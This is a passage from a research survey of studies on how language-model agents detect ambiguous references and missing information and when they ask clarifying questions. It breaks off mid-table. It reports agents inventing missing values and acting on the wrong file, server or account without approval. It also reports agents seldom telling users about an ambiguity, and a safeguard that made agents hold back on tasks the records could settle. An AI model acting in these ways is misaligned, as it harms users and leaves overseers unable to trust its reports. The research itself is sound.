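In a conversation, a model can also use common sense to rule out candidates, and it has options besides guessing and asking. In *It Depends*, Ellinger and Groh (2025) had models write one sentence about each of a few things, such as a helicopter, an owl and a drum, and then asked "Why can it fly?" The question had one sensible referent when the list contained only a helicopter and a drum, and two when it also included an owl.

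All five models handled more than 90% of the one-referent questions correctly. On the English questions with two referents, GPT-4o scored 81%, Qwen3-32B 76% and DeepSeek v3 61%, while GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B each scored about 14%. A reply to these questions counted as correct if it asked which thing the user meant, hedged ("If you mean the owl..."), or explained both. Asking was the least common of the three. Across five languages, GPT-4o hedged on 35% of the two-referent questions and asked on 5%, and Qwen3-32B hedged on 41% and asked on 8%.

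Explaining both is often better than asking here, since the user gets the answer at once and spends only a few extra seconds reading about owls. A study that counts only clarifying questions would leave out these responses, so the stronger models would appear to detect the ambiguity nearly as rarely as the weaker ones.

Changes to the prompt easily disrupted the stronger models' good behaviour, though. When the user added "Respond in simple language", GPT-4o's score fell from 81% to 18%, because it usually explained one referent and didn't mention the other. Telling it to first use common sense to resolve the ambiguity, and to ask if the question was still open, lowered the score to 44%. GPT-4o ruled out the drum but then settled on one of the two remaining candidates about half the time. Its choice depended partly on order. When the positions varied, it mentioned the last item considerably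 more often than the middle one.

Ellinger and Groh also trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of good and bad replies, all about flying. On questions about other properties, such as swimming or climbing trees, its score when two referents were possible rose from 13% to 96%. But it also asked for clarification and hedged far more often when only one referent made sense. As in the sentence tests, much of the gain came from a greater tendency to treat references as ambiguous.

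Newer chat models still tend to answer ambiguous queries rather than ask what the user means. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 several kinds of ambiguous queries without hinting that they were ambiguous. The models usually tried to answer in the first turn, often based on a wrong assumption. The experiment wasn't specific to ambiguous references.

### What people do instead of asking

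People seldom ask clarifying questions about ambiguous references. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations from a block-building game in which an "architect" who can see the target structure gives instructions to a "builder". The conversations contain 182 clarifying questions and another 218 that ask for confirmation. Expert annotators marked 40 references as ambiguous, and only one of these had a clarifying question near it.

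Some of the 40 didn't matter. When the architect types "that's perfect", the builder doesn't need to know exactly what "that" is, so the message isn't underspecified under this report's definition. In other cases, the builder guessed. When one architect asked for blocks on each side of "the previous one", the builder placed them around the wrong block. After the architect corrected the mistake, the builder fixed it and asked "like that?" People mainly asked about missing details of the task, such as the colour or orientation of the blocks.

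When language models took the builder's place, Llama 3.3 70B asked five questions that addressed the ambiguity in the 16 ambiguous references to objects in the game. Other models asked up to three, and people asked none. This doesn't show that the models were better at noticing ambiguity, because they were told that they "MUST include a question" if anything was potentially unclear, and Llama 3.3 asked 383 questions in all. The people had no such instruction, and they had good reason to guess, since a misplaced block takes a moment to remove and the architect was watching.

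### When the wrong referent is the wrong target

An agent that misreads a reference may delete the wrong branch of a codebase or restart the wrong server, often with nobody watching. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench to measure such errors on 69 server-administration and software-release tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. Each task has a fixed environment and one intended action, and only the wording of the instruction changes. The wording varies in how clearly it states the action (four levels), how precisely it identifies the target (four levels), and whether the action falls on a contained system or a shared one where mistakes spread (two levels). That gives 32 versions of each task and 2,208 instructions in total. At the vaguest target level, the instruction uses a phrase like "the old one" that matches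 several objects.

The agents ran without anyone approving their actions. After each run, a program checked what had changed in the system against a list of what should have changed. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent that took action changed something other than the intended object, pooled over five combinations of model and harness.

| What varies in the instruction | Clearest or safest wording | Vaguest or riskiest wording |
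|---|---|---|
| Which object to act on | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| What to do | 31.9% | 50.4% |
| Whether mistakes would spread | 37.3% | 37.6% |

Each row averages over the other two factors, so even the clearest statement of what to do has a wrong-target rate of 32%. Vagueness about the target hurt performance by far the most. When the instruction named a unique object, agents could often work out what to do with it, but they couldn't identify the object just from knowing what to do.

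The agents were only slightly less likely to act on a vague target. They acted in 70.9% of runs at the clearest level and 59.5% at the vaguest. Multiplying these by the wrong-target rates, they changed a wrong object in about 7% of all runs when the target was clear and 45% when it was vaguest. The last row of the table is also worrying, because the agents acted just as readily, and just as wrongly, when the instruction indicated that a mistake would affect a shared system. (The benchmark also scores whether agents went beyond the permitted scope, which has more to do with unstated restrictions.)

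How often agents asked the user a question depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of all runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% or 44.5%, depending on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in its maker's harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode, an open-source harness, where it more often stopped after describing what it would do. Ji and colleagues suggest that an explicit tool for asking the user explains the difference, but didn't test this separately.

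Agents asked steadily more often as the target became vaguer. The trend was less steady as the action became vaguer: Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30%, 34%, 63% and then 50% of runs. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that an agent facing a vague target can see the candidates and ask which one the user means, whereas a vague purpose gives it nothing definite to ask about. This is plausible, and it would make referential ambiguity one of the easier types to turn into a good question, even though agents often fail to ask it.

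The wrong-target rates probably overstate the danger of everyday requests. Each task accepts only one object as correct, even when the wording fits several, so a reasonable guess can count as an error. The agents also had no shared history to draw on, whereas a colleague might know from last week's meeting which release "the bad one" was. The models are also smaller than those a company would likely choose for delicate work in late 2026.

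Requiring agents to be sure of the target before acting prevents these errors, but the agents then complete far fewer tasks. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) gave five models 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" about a launch. The models always chose the right tool, but when they had to act, they used it on the wrong person, file or event in 24–26% of runs. The researchers then added a check that let the agent act only if one candidate clearly fit better than the others. Wrong-target actions fell to zero, but task completion also fell, from 74% to 32%.

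Suresh Babu and Indukuri report no unnecessary questions under this check, but they counted only questions on tasks with a single plausible candidate. Their scores imply that the target was impossible to work out in only 5 of the 60 tasks, yet agents with the check held back in 68% of runs. In most of those runs, the dates, owners or other details on file identified the right target. The check again produced more hits but many more false alarms, and with only 60 tasks, that pattern matters more than the exact figures.

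A correct result can hide an ambiguous request, because an agent may guess the right meaning without asking. In *EgoUseBench*, a 2026 benchmark of computer-using agents, a user asks for the candy right next to a blue Airheads bag, but there is candy on both sides of the bag. Only one of four agents asked which side the user meant, yet all four put the same candy in the cart. The researchers examined 78 successful runs, and in 69 of them the agent made its final selection while at least two readings of the request still called for different choices.

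### Looking before asking

An agent can look for more evidence, which the sentence tests don't allow. If a user says "send Sam the report", the agent can open Friday's calendar entry and see which Sam is attending. Asking straight away would waste the user's time, so a good policy is to look first and ask only if the records leave more than one candidate.

How agents handle an ambiguous request depends on the records they find. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched, and varied what the search tool returned. The table shows how often agents went ahead with the irreversible action. The newest models in the table are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

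| What the search returns when two reservations match | 36 earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation and no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| One reservation and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

When only one reservation existed, the earlier agents acted in 80% of runs and the newest models in 96–100%. The newest models therefore distinguished the two situations almost perfectly, as long as the tool gave the number of matches. When there was a second reservation, they always opened it and then did not act. Most earlier agents could report the count correctly when asked, but many still acted on the reservation they could already see. Adding "There is only one" to the request, which the count contradicted, raised the share of runs in which the more reliable of these agents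 acted from 65% to 78%.

More reasoning helped when the model could find evidence of the ambiguity. The open model gpt-oss-120b opened the second record in under 10% of runs at low reasoning effort and in over 90% at high effort. At high effort, it acted in under 5% of runs when two records matched, but still acted nearly every time when only one did. The extra effort helped it catch more ambiguous requests without adding false alarms, unlike the prompts in the pronoun experiment.

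If a search returns the same result whether one reservation matches or two, the agent has the same evidence in both cases and can't tell them apart by reasoning. Before it asks anything, it must therefore act equally often in both. Its hit rate and false alarm rate are equal, and a more cautious prompt can only raise or lower them together. Zhao and colleagues prove this and confirm it in their tests. When the tool gave a count, a prompt line telling agents to do only what the user's words authorised cut the earlier agents' rate of acting from 54% to 9%. When the tool returned only the first match, the line made most agents much more hesitant, but each agent's rate of acting with one record stayed within 9 percentage points of its rate with two. The note in the table has a similar weakness, since it made the newest models hold back in most runs even when there was only one reservation.

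The same thing can happen in a standard benchmark. In the retail part of tau-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, one tool looks up customers by name and postcode and returns only the first match. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to 87 tasks. When the tool returned the added customer first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. Tools that return only one match may be uncommon outside benchmarks. Many of the deployed lookup tools the researchers surveyed don't indicate when they have left records out, but nearly all return at least ten, enough to show both customers.

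Showing the agent every match carries its own risk, because a clarifying question can reveal the candidates. When agents could see both accounts, they passed on some of the other customer's details in 30–39% of conversations. When the tool partly hid the addresses, they often asked "which of these is yours?" and read out the other customer's street name. The best design withheld both accounts until the user gave a street address that matched one. Agents then completed 66.5% of tasks, about the same as when only one customer matched, although this assumes the user is honest and knows the address.

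Records can also narrow a reference without settling it. *Time and Space* (2026), a design for personal assistants' memory, gives the example of a user who calls both their mother and their mother-in-law "mom". A bank transfer labelled "mom living expenses" suggests that the payee is one of them, but doesn't show which. The design keeps both people as candidates until a second source or the user confirms which one is meant, because a wrong link is indistinguishable from a correct one once it is saved.

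If neither the records nor the user can settle a reference in time, an agent could guess, show the result and correct it, as the block-builders did. This works only if the action is reversible and the agent tells the user it was unsure. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a way to undo their actions, those that had been holding back acted more often. But 12 agents acted when the search counted a second record, and 11 of them told the user about that record in at most half of those runs.

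## Missing values in tool calls

A missing value should be easier to notice than a second Sam, because the software that needs the value can list it as required. Each tool an agent uses is a function. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool by its name, its fields, the values each field allows, and which fields are required. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is short structured text with the tool's name and values for its fields, and the harness runs it.

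For the request to move Friday's review with Sam, a calendar tool might have these fields:

| Field | Type | Required | Value from the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A calendar entry | Yes | Friday's review |
| New start | Date and time | Yes | None |
| Room | One of four rooms | No | None (keeps the current room) |
| Notify guests | Yes or no | No | None (the default is yes) |

The request doesn't include a new time, so the second field is empty. A few lines of code can check that every required field has a value and block the call if one is missing. This check catches every empty required field without interpreting English, so a missing required value is the easiest gap to detect automatically.

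However, the check inspects the model's call, not the user's request. If the model invents a time and writes "Monday 10:00", the field is filled and the call passes the check. The new calendar entry looks the same as if the user had chosen the time.

The check also ignores optional fields, some of which matter. If eight people are coming to the review, a room for four is too small, but the tool will accept it. In other cases, the tool has no field for the missing fact. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who orders kites and sleeping pads for a trip without giving the date. The agent needs the date to make sure the order arrives in time, but a shop can take the order without it.

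Finally, a value can be present but wrong. A type check will catch a word in a number field, but not a mistyped email address. The mail tool may return an error if the address doesn't exist, but if it belongs to a stranger, they will get the message.

### How often models ask for a missing value

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Ask*, had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for 100 real tools and sorted the flawed ones into four classes. They then built NoisyToolBench by adding the same kinds of flaw to 200 clear requests. The paper's 2025 version covers eight models, the newest being o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, so the absolute rates are out of date.

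The table shows how often models asked the expected question at any point in the task. For requests the tools couldn't fulfill, the right response was to tell the user so. "Told to ask" means the prompt listed the possible flaws, gave examples, and told the model to check for them before each call.

| Flaw | Share of volunteers' flawed requests | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, told to ask | Average of eight models | Average, told to ask |
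|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 56.0% | 52% | 90% | 38% | 78% |
| Several possible referents | 11.3% | 18% | 80% | 21% | 69% |
| Wrong value | 17.3% | 12% | 60% | 18% | 53% |
| Beyond the tools' abilities | 15.3% | 10% | 92% | 24% | 77% |

Missing information was the most common flaw and, on average, the one models asked about most. This is partly because a missing value leaves the model with nothing to copy into the call, while an ambiguous reference can still fill a field. For example, Wang and colleagues treat a request for the director of *The Matrix* as ambiguous because the title has several versions, but a model can copy "The Matrix" into a title field and produce a call that looks complete.

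Even so, GPT-4o failed to ask about missing information in nearly half the cases, and o3-mini never asked about any of the four flaws. The models sometimes guessed correctly, and o3-mini made the correct calls on 16% of the requests with missing information.

Wang and colleagues say that models invent values because they are trained to predict the next piece of text. This may explain why a model can easily produce a plausible date or city, but not why it uses one. When the prompt told o3-mini to ask about missing information, it did so 78% of the time, with the same training. Whether a model fills in missing values therefore depends heavily on its instructions, much as it did in the tests on ambiguous words and pronouns.

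Every request in NoisyToolBench is flawed, so the benchmark can't be used to measure a false alarm rate. Wang and colleagues tried the same prompt on 200 clear requests and found little change in success rates. For example, GPT-4o's rate fell from 54% to 51%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose from 60% to 64%. But an agent can ask needless questions and still succeed, so these figures don't rule out false alarms.

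GPT-4o often failed to make the correct calls even after asking for the missing information. When told to ask, it did so in 90% of cases but made the correct calls in only 58%.

### Tracking uncertainty field by field

An empty-field check treats every gap alike, whether the user left out one of two options or an entire address. Suri and colleagues replace the yes-or-no check with a score for each field. Their agent first has a language model draft one or more possible tool calls and mark any value it can't determine as unknown. The agent then scores each field as follows:

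- A field with a value scores 1.
- An empty field with *n* possible values scores 1/*n*.
- An empty field with unlimited possible values scores 0.0001.

Multiplying the field scores gives the certainty of the whole call. If the best draft's certainty is high enough, the agent runs that draft. Otherwise, it considers asking a question.

In the calendar example, the event scores 1, the new start 0.0001, the room 1/4 and the notification setting 1/2, so the call's certainty is 0.0000125. If the user then says "Monday at ten", the certainty rises to 1/8. A partial answer can also help. For example, a traveller who says "not business class" reduces three cabin classes to two, which raises that field's score from 1/3 to 1/2. The agent can also rule out values by checking the state of the system. If only one room is free, the unfilled room field scores 1, and the agent doesn't need to ask about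 it.

In the example, the certainty is still only 1/8 after the user has given the time, because two optional settings that the user may not care about are still unspecified. The formula counts possible values without considering how much the choice matters. When Suri and colleagues use the score in training, they count only the fields that the model includes in its draft. This avoids pointless questions about the notification setting, but it also means that an optional field that matters doesn't affect the score unless the model includes it.

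A more basic limitation is that any value scores 1, even one the model made up. If the draft contains "Monday 10:00", the new start counts as certain. The arithmetic therefore estimates only the size of a gap that the model has already marked as unknown, and deciding what to mark is still the hard part of detection. A harness could make it harder for the model to invent values by requiring it to cite the user's words or the tool output behind each one. Ambiguous names and mistyped addresses would still pass that test because they do come from the user.

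Suri and colleagues tested the method on ClarifyBench, their own benchmark, which has 92 tools for documents, vehicle controls, stock trading, travel and files. The benchmark includes 241 explicit requests, 213 ambiguous ones and 198 that would cause an error if the agent followed them literally. To make the ambiguous document requests, they took tool calls that had worked, hid up to three values, and had GPT-4o write requests that left those values out. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and makes follow-up requests. The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the agent's model.

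| Agent | Correct calls, ambiguous | Questions per task, ambiguous | Correct calls, explicit | Questions per task, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can ask questions | 42.9% | 2.68 | 61.2% | 2.15 |
| Can ask, with the tools' field definitions in the prompt | 55.7% | 2.56 | 68.1% | 2.10 |
| Scores each field | 59.7% | 1.39 | 71.7% | 1.08 |

The 7–39% gain the paper reports on ambiguous tasks is relative. In percentage points, the method beat the two agents in the table by 4 and 17. Putting the field definitions in the prompt, without any scoring, accounts for 13 of the 17 points. The main benefit of scoring the fields was that the agent asked about half as many questions.

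It is less clear that the method is better at telling ambiguous requests from explicit ones. The new agent asked 1.39 questions per ambiguous task and 1.08 per explicit task, a difference of 0.31, compared with 0.53 for the plain agent. It asks fewer questions on both kinds of task, which is good for users, but its questions are still poorly targeted. Some of the questions on explicit tasks may concern the follow-up requests, and an average doesn't show how many tasks had no questions. Still, a detector that worked well should produce a much larger difference.

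Suri and colleagues also used the certainty scores to train small models to choose between calling a tool, asking, declining and answering directly. They gave larger rewards for correctly calling a tool when the call's certainty was high, and for correctly asking when it was low. On When2Call, which tests these choices, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 36.7% to 62.9% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Training the larger model without the certainty scores raised its accuracy to only 45.1%. The training uses labelled examples that show when asking is the right choice, so the model gets no reward for calling a tool when it should have asked. The agent on ClarifyBench has no such labels to correct its choices.

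### Whether agents handle missing values best

If empty fields are as easy to notice in practice as in theory, agents should cope better with missing values than with other faults. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these faults directly. The researchers took tasks from existing sets and kept only those that older models could solve, which left 200 database and operating-system tasks and 150 tasks that use online services. They then introduced four kinds of fault into the instructions. In a fault of intention, the wording doesn't reveal the user's goal. A fault of premise is a false assumption, a fault of parameter affects a value the action needs, and a fault of expression is vague or ambiguous wording.

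The table gives averages for seven models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-v3.2. The first two columns of figures show how much of their original score the agents lost when they couldn't ask questions. The last two show their success on the database and operating-system tasks, where they had averaged 84% before the researchers added the faults.

| Fault | Loss, database and system tasks | Loss, online services | Success without asking | Success when allowed to ask |
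|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | 44% | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Premise | 41% | 34% | 50% | 59% |
| Parameter | 50% | 20% | 41% | 60% |
| Expression | 46% | 13% | 46% | 61% |

When the agent couldn't ask questions, parameter faults reduced success the most in database and system tasks, and second most, after false premises, in tasks with online services. In database and system tasks, asking questions helped most with parameter faults, raising success by 19 points, but this only brought it level with success on faults of expression. A likely reason for the large gain is that a missing value has a short, exact answer that the agent can put straight into its command.

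Agents were also bad at waiting for that answer. In database and system tasks where a risky action was possible, they held off until they had asked or refused in only about 29% of cases with parameter or premise faults, compared with nearly 60% for faults of intention. Part of this difference may arise because an agent that can't tell what the user wants may not know which risky action to take, while an agent that lacks only one value can make it up and proceed.

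The empty-field check can rarely work in Drift-Bench, so these results don't contradict the case for it. The benchmark's parameter faults include altered values and distracting details as well as missing values, and an altered value leaves no field empty. In the database tasks, the agent writes whole queries, and no list of required fields specifies which conditions a query needs. The agent can therefore leave out a condition or invent one and still produce a valid query.

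In one database task, the agent had to update a column with a "sensible" value where rows were "adequately related". DeepSeek-v3.2 noted the ambiguity but couldn't ask for clarification in that condition. It treated two rows as related because they had the same number of games played, and changed the data.

Online services do have named fields, but there the option to ask often lowered success. On parameter faults, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate fell from 50% to 2%, Llama 4's from 57% to 2% and Qwen3's from 67% to 18%, while the average for the other four models stayed at 52%. Bao and colleagues found that agents stopped following the required call format or gave up too early after an ordinary technical error. The three drops therefore reflect how these models combine conversation with strict formats more than whether they notice missing values.

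### Asking, reporting a problem and seeking approval

Chen and colleagues tested newer models on 516 tasks in nine simulated apps, including email, shopping and payments. They made three versions of each of 34 scenarios. In the first version, the agent must ask which of several options the user wants. In the second, the task is impossible as stated, and the agent must report this and get a new instruction. In the third, the agent knows what to do but needs the user's approval. Because all three versions come from the same scenarios, differences in results between them are unlikely to be due to the apps or the general difficulty of the tasks. The table shows the share of necessary questions and reports that agents made when they acted by writing code.

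| Model | Underspecified | Infeasible | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.8% | 81.4% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.0% | 80.4% | 75.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.0% | 81.4% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 43.1% | 71.6% | 75.6% |

All four models did worst on underspecified tasks. The examples suggest this is because nothing forces the agent to stop. If it tries to forward an email to an address that doesn't exist, the tool returns an error. In some of the approval tasks, the request tells the agent when to check with the user, such as when a brother's payment doesn't match the price of the items he wants. But if a user asks to send "the workout note" and has two workout notes, the agent can attach either one without an error.

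This may also explain why wrong values, the hardest class in NoisyToolBench, look easier here. Some of Chen and colleagues' infeasible tasks involve wrong values that the system exposes, such as the nonexistent email address. Chen and colleagues also used newer models and prompted them to ask for help instead of making assumptions, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable.

The prompt also means these figures don't show how often agents would ask on their own. On the underspecified tasks, only 48% of Claude Opus 4.7's questions matched one the researchers expected, although some of the others may have been reasonable. The harness also affected the results. When GPT-5.5 used ordinary tool calls instead of writing code, it asked only 37% of the necessary questions on underspecified tasks.

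Failing to get the missing information lowered completion rates. GPT-5.5 completed 83% of the underspecified tasks when the prompt included the user's answers, but only 38% when it had to ask for them. When the simulated user refused to answer, it still completed 25%, presumably because some of its guesses were right. Chen and colleagues list invented values among the agents' common failures. In these cases, the agent recognised that something was wrong with the task but made up the missing information instead of asking for it.

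## Missing facts in coding, planning and legal requests

A tool call has a list of required fields, but a bug report, a delivery plan or a legal question does not, so an agent can notice a missing fact only if it knows what the task needs. Huang and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that this makes missing information harder to detect than ambiguity. An ambiguous request contains its competing readings, they write, but nothing in an incomplete request shows that information is missing. The model can assume a value without saying so and answer confidently.

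They offer this claim as motivation without testing it, and both halves are too strong. Noticing that there is a second Georgia or a second Sam also takes knowledge that isn't in the request, and missing information can be obvious to someone who knows the job. A doctor who hears that a patient has pelvic pain will want to know whether it is acute or chronic, because the next examination depends on it. Testing the claim directly requires removing different kinds of information from the same task, as *AM-Bench* does.

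### Knowing that something is missing, and knowing what

Huang and colleagues test whether a model can identify which facts it lacks. Each of their problems is a set of variables linked by rules. The model receives some of the values, can request others one at a time, and has to find the value of one target variable. The researchers measure how much is missing by *k*, the smallest number of unknown variables that always settles the target. In their example, the model is told only that an animal can swim, which leaves a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Separating all four takes three more facts (whether the animal has gills, lays eggs or has feathers), so *k* is 3, although the fact about gills is enough if the animal is a shark.

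The 5,251 problems cover logic, school mathematics, gene regulation, clinical guidelines and the game of twenty questions. Each problem can have several hidden answers that fit the same starting information, and the researchers test each one, so a model can't do well by guessing the most likely answer.

On the logic problems, models had to say how many facts were missing, from none to four. Every problem had at least one missing fact, and models answered "none" for only 0.6% of them. This is weak evidence that models can recognize missing facts, because the question hinted that something was missing and there were no complete problems on which to measure false alarms. Models were much worse at counting the missing facts, giving the right number less than half the time when two or more were missing. When exactly two were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

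The models were even worse at identifying which facts were missing. No model picked the right set in more than 40% of problems with two missing facts, or 20% with three, and telling them how many facts were missing helped only a little. When given the missing values, the models solved the logic problems, so their difficulty was in choosing what to ask.

Models were more likely to end up with enough information when their first-turn reasoning included the specific variables that were missing. A general remark that more information was needed made almost no difference. A model's judgment that a request is incomplete may therefore predict little about whether it will ask for the right thing. When a poor first question was followed by a good second one, 12 of 14 models gathered enough information nearly as often (within five percentage points) as when their first question was right.

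The logic problems are also easier than real work in that they list every variable the model can ask about, including some it doesn't need, whereas real requests come with no such list. Recent models hardly ever failed on the school mathematics problems, where few steps separate the missing number from the answer, so the researchers had to write harder versions. A missing fact seems harder to find when more reasoning lies between it and the result.

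### Bug reports with the details removed

A programmer who reads "the export crashes" knows to ask which file, which version and what the error message was. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) tests whether coding agents do the same when given shortened versions of complete bug reports. The complete reports are the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test based on real reports from 12 open-source Python projects. Human reviewers had already judged these issues clear enough to solve, and each has unit tests that check the fix. GPT-4o shortened every issue, keeping the technical terms but dropping most of the detail, especially code snippets and error messages.

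In the detection test, an agent received either the full or the short version and could ask the user questions. A question within the first three turns counted as flagging the issue. The test used three prompts. The neutral prompt told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, the moderate one told it to check first that it had everything it needed, and the strong one told it that asking was critical to success. The table gives the hit rate on short issues, followed by the false alarm rate on full ones.

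| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern as GPT-4o did with ambiguous pronouns, but more strongly. When encouraged to ask questions, it asked about nearly everything and never distinguished between the two kinds of issue. With Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, the strong prompt raised the hit rate by 24 points over the moderate one and also lowered false alarms, so it improved the model's judgment as well as its readiness to ask. DeepSeek-v2 asked less often the more strongly the prompt encouraged questions, and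 nobody has explained why. When the prompt didn't mention questions, every model started work on the short issue without asking any.

The short issues were easy to recognise, though, because they had little code, few error messages and a uniform style. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that reports people had really left incomplete contained more code, error messages, links and half-finished sentences. An agent that asked whenever an issue had no code snippet would probably have scored well on the short issues without understanding the bug, so Claude Sonnet 4's success is less impressive and the failure of most models is more surprising.

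In a separate experiment, the researchers required the models to ask questions of a simulated user, GPT-4o, which had the full issue and the locations of the files to change. Every model solved more of the short issues than it did without asking, by up to 74%, but fewer than it solved with the full text. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached about 80% of its full-text score, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%.

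Claude Sonnet 4 recovered only 61% of its score on the full issues. It solved 41.8% of the short issues after asking questions, barely more than Claude Sonnet 3.5 (39.6%), although these figures imply that it solved far more of the full ones (roughly 69% against 50%). Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that training doesn't prepare newer models to use what users tell them. It's also possible that about four questions can't restore all the details GPT-4o removed, in which case even a much better model would solve few additional short issues. Qwen 3 Coder, which never asked by choice, solved 46% when it had to ask. It may have solved some of these from memory, since in the runs without questions it filled gaps with its own knowledge of these well-known projects.

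The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first, then asked about what they couldn't find there, such as the expected behaviour or exactly how the program failed. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about implementation details that a person reporting a bug wouldn't know. Llama 3.1 asked few questions, and those were general, such as whether any workarounds existed. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-v2 asked for file locations, which an agent can find on its own, in about 30% of issues, compared with 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

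In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) use a separate agent to look for gaps, so that the one writing the code doesn't also have to decide whether the report is complete. On a shortened version of SWE-bench Verified, their system solved 69.4% of issues with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent using the same model. They describe this as closing the gap with agents that have full instructions. Models recognise an ambiguous question much more often than they ask about it, so separate detection makes sense, because an agent that only looks for gaps has no competing instruction to produce a fix. But the extra agent also gives each issue a second look, which might raise the score on its own.

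Edwards and Schuster also found that the system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones, and they call its uncertainty well calibrated. This behaviour is sensible, but complexity is not the same as missing information. Even a one-line fix can depend on a choice that only the user can make, and a hard bug may come with a complete report.

A later paper, *CONTRA* (2026), finds that this system and others that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. *CONTRA* proposes a wide range of questions, then tries to keep only those whose answers would change how the program behaves. With at most five questions per task, it had a higher F1 than *Ask or Assume?* on all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

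*ClarEval*, a coding benchmark, compares missing information with vague wording. It has three altered versions of each of 750 programming problems. One removes the goal ("Write a function to process them"), one removes a condition such as "shortest", and one replaces a technical term with a vague one, such as "organize" for "sort". *ClarEval* concludes that agents readily detect missing information but struggle with vague terms, which contradicts the claim that missing information leaves no trace.

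The results don't support ranking the three types by how detectable they are. On average, the eleven agents recovered 71% of the missing requirements in conversation when goals were missing, 70% when conditions were missing and 71% when terms were vague. The results for opening questions can't be compared by type because the paper prints the same figures for two different measures. When GPT-4o wrote code without asking, it passed the tests on 9.8%, 10.4% and 6.7% of problems respectively, compared with 89% for the clear versions. These percentages are consistent with a set of 164 problems, in which case the largest difference between types would be six problems. The prompt also told every agent to ask if anything was unclear, and all the problems were unclear, so *ClarEval* is a better measure of whether agents ask useful questions than of whether they notice a gap.

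### Plans that depend on facts outside the records

Many details removed from a request are not worth asking about, but studies that shorten requests usually treat them all as if they were. Scale Labs, which built the LHAW tasks, sorts the details it removes by running agents without them and checking whether the result fails, varies or stays the same. This sorting depends on which agents are used. In planning problems, a program can calculate exactly how much a fact matters.

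*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test the questions an agent asks in Ask2Decide, a set of 43 tasks such as routing vans, rostering nurses and assigning aircraft to gates. The agent gets a short request, the organisation's records and a solver, which is a program that finds the best plan for a fully stated problem. An operator, played by a person or a language model, has notes about the current day that the records lack, such as that a truck has broken down or a nurse's certificate has lapsed.

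To score a plan, the researchers check it against the true situation. A plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to 1. They then define the *regret* of not knowing a fact by comparing two versions of the problem, one in which the fact holds and one in which it doesn't:

regret = the minimum, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it doesn't)

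The agent picks the plan whose worse outcome is least bad, and the regret is how bad that outcome is. If one plan is best in both versions, the regret is zero and the question isn't worth asking.

A missing fact can sound important without changing the best plan. In a task about blending candy, the records have outdated prices for two ingredients. The new price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so relying on the old price causes zero regret. The new price of maltose does change the best blend, so the agent needs to know it.

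The regret of a missing fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task with two vehicles that collect passengers, vehicle 1 has to return by 10:00, but the records say 11:40. This fact has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that has only the records, and 0.007 for one that knows the other hidden facts. A 25-minute limit on each ride has the opposite pattern, with a regret of 0 for an agent that has only the records and 0.141 for one that knows the rest. An agent therefore can't work from a fixed list of important questions, and may need to reconsider what to ask after every answer.

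Many of the facts that matter have what the researchers call a twin, a fact of the same form about another object that doesn't affect which plan is best. In the passenger task, vehicle 2 also has to be back earlier than recorded, at 10:40, but this doesn't change the best plan. The table shows what information four models obtained before submitting their first plan, and how good that plan was.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Loss of first plan | Loss with all facts given | Facts that matter, learned | Twins, learned |
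|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
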